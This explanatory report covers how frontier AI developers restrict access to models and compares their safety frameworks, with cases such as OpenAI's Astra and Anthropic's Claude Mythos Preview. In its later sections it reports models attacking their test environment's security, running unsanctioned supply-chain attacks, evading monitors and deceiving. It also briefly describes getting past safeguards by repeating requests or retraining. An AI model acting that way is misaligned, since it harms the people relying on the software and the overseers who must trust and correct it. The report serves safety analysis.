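# How frontier AI developers control access to powerful models, and the case for and against setting the rules first

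## What a developer can withhold, and from whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. After finishing a model, the company must decide who may use it, for which purposes and with what protection against misuse. Developers put many models on general release, making them available to any paying or registered customer. They offer a few only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and keep some inside the company.

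Companies have made most of these decisions without a common standard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no agreed test for when a developer may publish an advanced model. One company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Several developers have written their own rules, and in 2026 the US government began to decide who could use some models. Supporters of early company rules expect rivals and legislators to copy them. Critics reply that such rules do not bind the company that wrote them, that they serve its business, or that they give a private firm power it should not have.

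### The separate controls

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run or change the model without the developer. Most other controls depend on keeping the weights private. A developer that keeps them private can still sell use of the model. Customers type requests into a website or send them from a program through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers receive only the answers.

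Debate about release often considers only the choice between an API and published weights. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) object that this merges the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. In practice, the decision about access has several parts that a company can settle separately.

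A developer can use the same model weights with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for customers it trusts. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests or answers and block, redirect or flag dangerous ones. OpenAI illustrated the strict setting with a request that GPT-5.5 write working code to exploit a known vulnerability in the web software React. By default, the service either flagged the conversation as a possible cybersecurity risk, with a link to a verification programme for security workers, or declined and offered defensive alternatives, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions.

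A developer can also limit what its model is used for. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a text model from 2020. The company treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case (writing social media posts). A hosted service can also refuse accounts based on location or identity, such as those from a particular country or a rival firm. Shevlane suggests that developers could refuse governments that want AI for political repression. Licence terms on downloaded weights give much less protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

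Finally, a company can restrict its own staff's access. A model may be writing code or running experiments inside the company before any customer can use it, and management can limit it to one team or open it to all employees.

### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) arranges these choices on a six-level scale, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. More open releases let outsiders study and audit a system more thoroughly but leave the developer with less control over the risks.

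| Level | What outsiders receive | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Delay or cancel the next stage |
| Hosted | Answers through a website or app | Midjourney | Monitor, revoke, correct |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own programs, sometimes with limited retraining | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Monitor, revoke, correct |
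| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B | Set licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | Publish a new version that users may ignore |

Solaiman's "fully closed" category includes systems kept from most of the developer's own employees as well as from the public. At the extreme, only a select group inside the company knows the system exists.

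Staged release is hard to place on the scale because it sets the timing of access rather than the amount. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between the stages, but each stage permanently released a downloadable model. In 2022, Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

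The scale also measures what a developer offers, which can differ from what people can use. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the two and adds that access requires resources, usability and usefulness. People without the hardware to run a very large model get little direct use from its public weights, while a chatbot with secret weights may have millions of users.

### Structured access, and the powers that end with publication

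The largest drop on Solaiman's scale comes between an API and a download. Shevlane's account of structured access explains why. Under structured access, people use a model through an interface that the developer controls. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the model or building a copy to escape the use controls. Use controls are fragile on their own, since a user who can retrain a model can train the refusals out of it.

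Publishing only part of a system does not limit it to harmless uses. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. The researchers released the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive answers.

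A developer that hosts its model can monitor requests for patterns of abuse. It can also close an account, withdraw a capability that proves harmful or retire the model. If someone discovers a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, the developer can repair the safeguard for every user at once. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. They can ask websites to stop distributing the file, but they cannot control the copies people already have.

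Safeguards inside a model offer only weak protection once the model is published. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip the safeguards and post the modified model for ordinary users to download. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data a more durable protection, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing information when using the model.

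Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed a hosted, closed model's protections through the developer's own retraining service. But a host can detect such an attack and shut it off.

Withholding the weights also denies users some benefits. AISI lists running a model privately with no data returning to the developer, building on a stable version that no provider can change or discontinue, and doing safety research that requires the weights. A developer that withholds the weights can still release them later, but it cannot take them back after publishing them. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore released its own GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

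### One request with two meanings

Access is harder to control because many dangerous requests look harmless. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same ability can serve harmful and beneficial ends. For example, a user might paste in a program and write "find the flaws in this code". The user may be a defender who maintains the program and wants to repair it before anyone else notices the errors, or an attacker who copied it from a public website and wants to break into the computers that run it. Both would write the same request, and the same correct answer would help either of them.

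OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly the same sentence as an example of an ambiguous request, and acknowledges that restrictions on such requests have hindered legitimate security work. A better classifier would only partly solve this, because the text may contain no sign of the user's intention. Without other evidence, the developer must either deny defenders a useful tool or give it to attackers as well. Verification programmes therefore use evidence from outside the request, such as the user's identity, employer and record.

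### Marginal risk

How much harm a refusal prevents also depends on what the user can get elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the danger a model adds beyond what is already possible with other available models and tools. To estimate it, an analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the existing risk and defences, and then assesses what the model changes. Finally, the analyst judges how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete.

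In one of their two examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. In the other, sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable, because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone.

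Judgements of this kind go out of date quickly, and the low estimate from 2024 is no longer reliable without new evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Judged by marginal risk, the right level of restriction depends on what rivals offer. If only one company's model can perform a dangerous task, withholding it keeps the ability from most people. Once a comparable model is free to download, the same restriction mainly inconveniences the company's own customers. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It also found that GLM-5.2's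 safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. From June onwards, a strict refusal by Opus 4.6 therefore protected the public less than it had in the spring, although Opus 4.6 had not changed. Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards, do not reflect this difference if they are based only on tests of the developer's own model.

Marginal risk can mislead when each developer takes the latest rival as its baseline. Each release may then look like a small step while the total danger grows, so Tse and colleagues want periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against treating a hosted model as a safe baseline, since its safeguards may fail too. They concede that marginal risk cannot settle a release decision alone, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the drawbacks of withholding the model.

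### Three aims of restriction

Developers restrict access for different reasons, and arguments about their policies often slide from one to another.

One aim is to prevent misuse. The danger is a person who wants to do harm with a model that works as intended, so it makes sense to vet users, filter requests and close accounts.

Another aim of restricting access is to keep control of the model itself, which may pursue its tasks in ways its developer did not intend and cannot stop. Vetting customers does little to prevent this, since it could happen while a trustworthy engineer is running the model. The useful measures are testing the model before use, limiting the systems it can reach, and restricting its use inside the company. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they argue, there is no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than proprietary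 release does. They may be right about how likely such a failure is, but a developer that discovers the fault after publishing the weights can no longer withdraw the model.

The remaining aim is to protect a commercial lead. A rival can learn from published methods or train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Bans on use by competitors and secrecy about training serve this aim directly.

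A single restriction can serve several aims, so it is hard to infer a developer's motives from what it does. Solaiman notes that companies withhold training code and technical details for reasons of competition, intellectual property and misuse. Shevlane reports that both commercial interest and fear of mass-produced disinformation motivated the limits on GPT-3. A cap on the number of requests slows both spammers and competitors trying to copy the model. A restriction with a commercial motive can still prevent harm, but showing that it protects revenue does not establish that it does.

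### The position in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the strongest models, with Google close behind. In mid-November, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the same two models lead the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight models are some months behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in overall capability between January and May, and a lag of six to seven months in cyber capability in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw the gap on its own index widen from 3 points to 12 in October, though it changed the tests at the same time. These rankings cover only models that outsiders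 can test. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

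## Written rules that tie release to what a model can do

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by applying a policy they wrote earlier, called a frontier safety framework. In it, a developer explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do about the results. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

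Under most frameworks, if tests show that a model has a certain capability, the developer must have a specified safeguard in place before it releases the model, or in some cases before it trains the model further. For example, a company might promise that once its model can help a science graduate make a known biological weapon, it will not sell the model without classifiers that block such requests. The company makes this promise before it has a finished product and a launch date, which makes it harder to argue later that the danger is acceptable.

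*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the idea that is stricter than the leading companies' policies and draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer chooses one measurable sign of danger and one measure of how well its safeguards work. When the first reaches a set threshold, the second must reach its own threshold, or the developer pauses. The thresholds leave a margin for error because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

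### What the three main policies cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) comes closest to a plain if-then rule. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

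To place a model on this scale, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker would try to get past the refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal advisory group weighs the scores alongside other evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and one concerns automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every developer should do.

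Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included all four risk areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated machine-learning research. Google DeepMind also considers instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out that steps such as evading oversight would serve its goals.

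| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed in February 2026 | Under study, no threshold | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Yes |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Yes |
| Models acting against their developer | One threshold | Under study; extra safeguards once a model is High in another area | Yes, through instrumental reasoning |
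| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Removed in April 2025 | Yes |

These differences affect which models trigger a rule. A model that could break into well-defended computer systems would trigger OpenAI's strictest requirements, but that ability alone would not cross any threshold at Anthropic. Any limit Anthropic puts on a model because of its hacking skill therefore comes from a decision made outside the threshold table. Anthropic had listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, though never as a formal category. Williams and Freund note that it dropped these references in February 2026 without explaining why, and suggest that it may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

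The companies differ in how precisely they describe their safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against weapons misuse, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls on the weights. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider set of uses. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and gives examples that it warns are not a checklist. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strong because a company that decides for itself when a risk is small enough can meet the requirement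 with weak evidence.

### Escape clauses

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Because the clause considers marginal risk, meaning the risk added to what already exists, several companies could each lower their safeguards slightly in turn. Fortune (2025) contrasted the clause with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

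Anthropic began with a much narrower exception, reserving the right in 2023 to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on course to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, the second version widened the exception to cover any other developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this exception, which appeared in a footnote, made all of Anthropic's promises conditional in principle, although many readers thought they were binding and Anthropic did not correct that impression.

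Google DeepMind has less need for a formal exception. Stelling and colleagues found that it relies heavily on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which leaves the decision open from the start.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", which implied that it would pause if the measures were not ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such language. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

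Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and some of its former promises became recommendations. The most concrete was a promise to protect the weights of future, more capable models at roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic now recommends that standard to all developers and commits itself only to the ASL-3 security it already has. It also stopped promising an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced to an acceptable level the risks from models able to automate junior research work.

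In exchange, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all the models it has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic estimates the danger that remains after its safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress publicly. By April it had met two of the goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal study of its data retention rules.

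Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a company pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace of AI development. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to pay for very costly protections or stop work.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it kept the promise on paper and then used the exception, it would have reason to claim that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. They preferred an open admission, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. Still, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model without adequate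 safeguards would have visibly breached the old policy, whereas the new one lets Anthropic publish a report that calls the risk high, argue that release is justified anyway, and still comply.

In August 2026, just after OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to support this claim. This early use of a risk report let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasoning, though the company was assessing its own safeguards.

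The policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Thresholds separate from safeguards; new threshold for AI research; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Research threshold split in two; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
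| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for the company's trustees over outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the research threshold; fewer staff see complete Risk Reports |

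Even a small revision can change which models a threshold covers. Under Anthropic's February definition, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a team build something "far beyond" COVID-19 in its effects. Since May, the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The new definition requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon, so it is not clearly stricter or looser overall.

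### A threshold that resists measurement

The threshold for automated research has caused the most trouble. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to identify when AI is speeding up AI development so much that new dangers could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. In 2025 it divided the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

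The lower level soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the level. The remaining question in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was whether a model could "compress" two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

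Some readers took this to mean that researchers became twice as productive, and others that AI capabilities as a whole improved twice as fast. These can differ, because doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the improvement in capabilities.

By July the definition had grown to several paragraphs. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it sustained before AI contributed significantly to research.

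Anthropic gives an example of what it means for progress to double. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, making training effectively 3 × 3 = 9 times larger. Two such years make it 9 × 9 = 81 times larger, so progress has doubled when an 81-fold increase happens in a single year.

The calculation is simple, but it requires Anthropic to estimate a pace of progress that it cannot observe. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly increase from 9-fold to 3-fold, which is half the normal pace because two 3-fold increases make a 9-fold one. If AI researchers bring it back to 9-fold, they have doubled the pace from what it would have been without them. But the overall pace is no faster than normal, and Anthropic decided in July that such a case does not count. It reasons that if other factors keep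 slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue. In the same revision, it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI classifies a model as Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. A company whose models tripled the pace of progress could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold for the same danger but not OpenAI's.

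### Astra, from test to release

Cyber capability is easier to test, because a model either breaks into a system or fails to. In 2026 OpenAI applied its Critical level for the first time, to a model called Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, known as zero-days, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

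On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. The company moved testing of Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

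In a stronger instruction for this situation, the framework committed OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When a model did, the framework still did not specify the safeguards, and OpenAI worked them out while the model was already in development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company told journalists it was still rewriting the document.

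It is also unclear whether development halted. OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful behaviour) until 28 August. Smaller-scale work resumed after the two weeks under stricter controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to the framework's promise. OpenAI later said instead that the pause came after another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Taken literally, "halt further development" would have covered all work on Astra. OpenAI could answer that it only suspected the Critical level in August and had the safeguards ready by the time it confirmed the rating.

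OpenAI gave that confirmation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

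The threshold still left room for judgement because it referred to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI had described in detail successes against only one browser and one operating system. An outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found mixed results when it compared the two models on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. On complete attacks that require planning and recovery from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. OpenAI could have defended a lower rating on this evidence, but it chose the higher one, which placed heavier duties on the company.

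The safeguards had to address both misuse by criminals and harmful actions by Astra itself. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring would have had to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

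The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is less reassuring. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. But in late September, AISI found in its own simulations that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's result therefore does not establish that the safeguard works in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra went on general release on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to.

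OpenAI has since proposed a broader rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a fixed practice.

### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much such policies commit a company to. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

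Each framework received a score on each criterion, from 0% if the company did not mention the matter to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we may consider" scored lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that readers can dispute individual scores.

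| Framework | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for the Canadian company Cohere. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, drawn from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every point would score 54%, three times the median (bottom row of the table). All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and hardly any described a way to discover dangers that were not already on their lists.

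A score of this kind shows how specific a company's promises are and whether an outsider could tell if it had broken them, but not whether the company keeps them. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Anthropic's own review in 2024 found smaller lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The people responsible for a policy can also change while the text stays the same. OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

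The scores also don't measure whether a promise is any good. A company could earn full marks for a clearly defined threshold that it had set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers a company's conduct and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped one of the companies, the Emirati firm G42, write the framework that took third place.

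Scores also go out of date when companies rewrite their policies. Anthropic's 34% is for a version it replaced in February 2026. Under the study's scoring rules, the new version's move from promises to recommendations would probably lower the score, and its new Risk Reports might raise it.

Legal enforcement could make developers follow their frameworks more closely. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework covering its duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, but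 breaking that framework's promise to halt development would not necessarily violate the Frontier Governance Framework.

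## Withholding a model from the public

A developer withholds a model when it finishes the model but does not release it to the public. The developer's staff and selected partners may still use it.

News reports often describe other decisions in the same words as withholding. In a delay, the developer moves a planned date. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main phase of training, so Anthropic had no finished version of that model to withhold. In a staged release, the developer plans from the start to widen access in steps. In a permanent refusal, the developer finishes a version and decides never to offer it.

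On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Associated Press called the decision a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI dropped that version but was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

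### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The best-known early case is OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but declined to release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists the abuses the company had in mind, including fake news, emails that impersonate someone, and automated abuse on social media.

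OpenAI published a small version immediately, with 124 million parameters, or weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Before the full release, four research institutions studied the 774-million version and the full model. Cornell University examined whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the model's writing.

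The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the small increase since August as a reason to publish, but this was weak evidence that the release as a whole was safe, because OpenAI had published the August version only three months earlier.

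OpenAI also found no strong evidence of misuse, although it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. It had concluded in August that staged release combined with research partnerships was likely to be a "key foundation of responsible publication". The AI company Hugging Face had copied the approach, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

Withholding GPT-2 had lost most of its protective value by then. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and other developers published larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other researchers an example of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

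### Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI had worried about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had already seen Claude Mythos Preview build working attacks on real software when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said this ability was its main reason for withholding the model from general release.

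In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more cases. Willison (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the test measured skill at building attacks rather than finding new flaws.

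Mythos Preview also found new flaws, including a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system, that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. It combined four flaws in a web browser to escape the barriers that separate a web page from the rest of the computer. It also wrote an attack that gave a stranger full control of a server running FreeBSD, another operating system.

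Anthropic withheld the model from the public, but its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

### Who could use it

Anthropic gave outside organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with roughly 50 partners that maintain software much of the world relies on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work, such as searching their own systems for flaws, protecting individual devices and running simulated attacks. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software.

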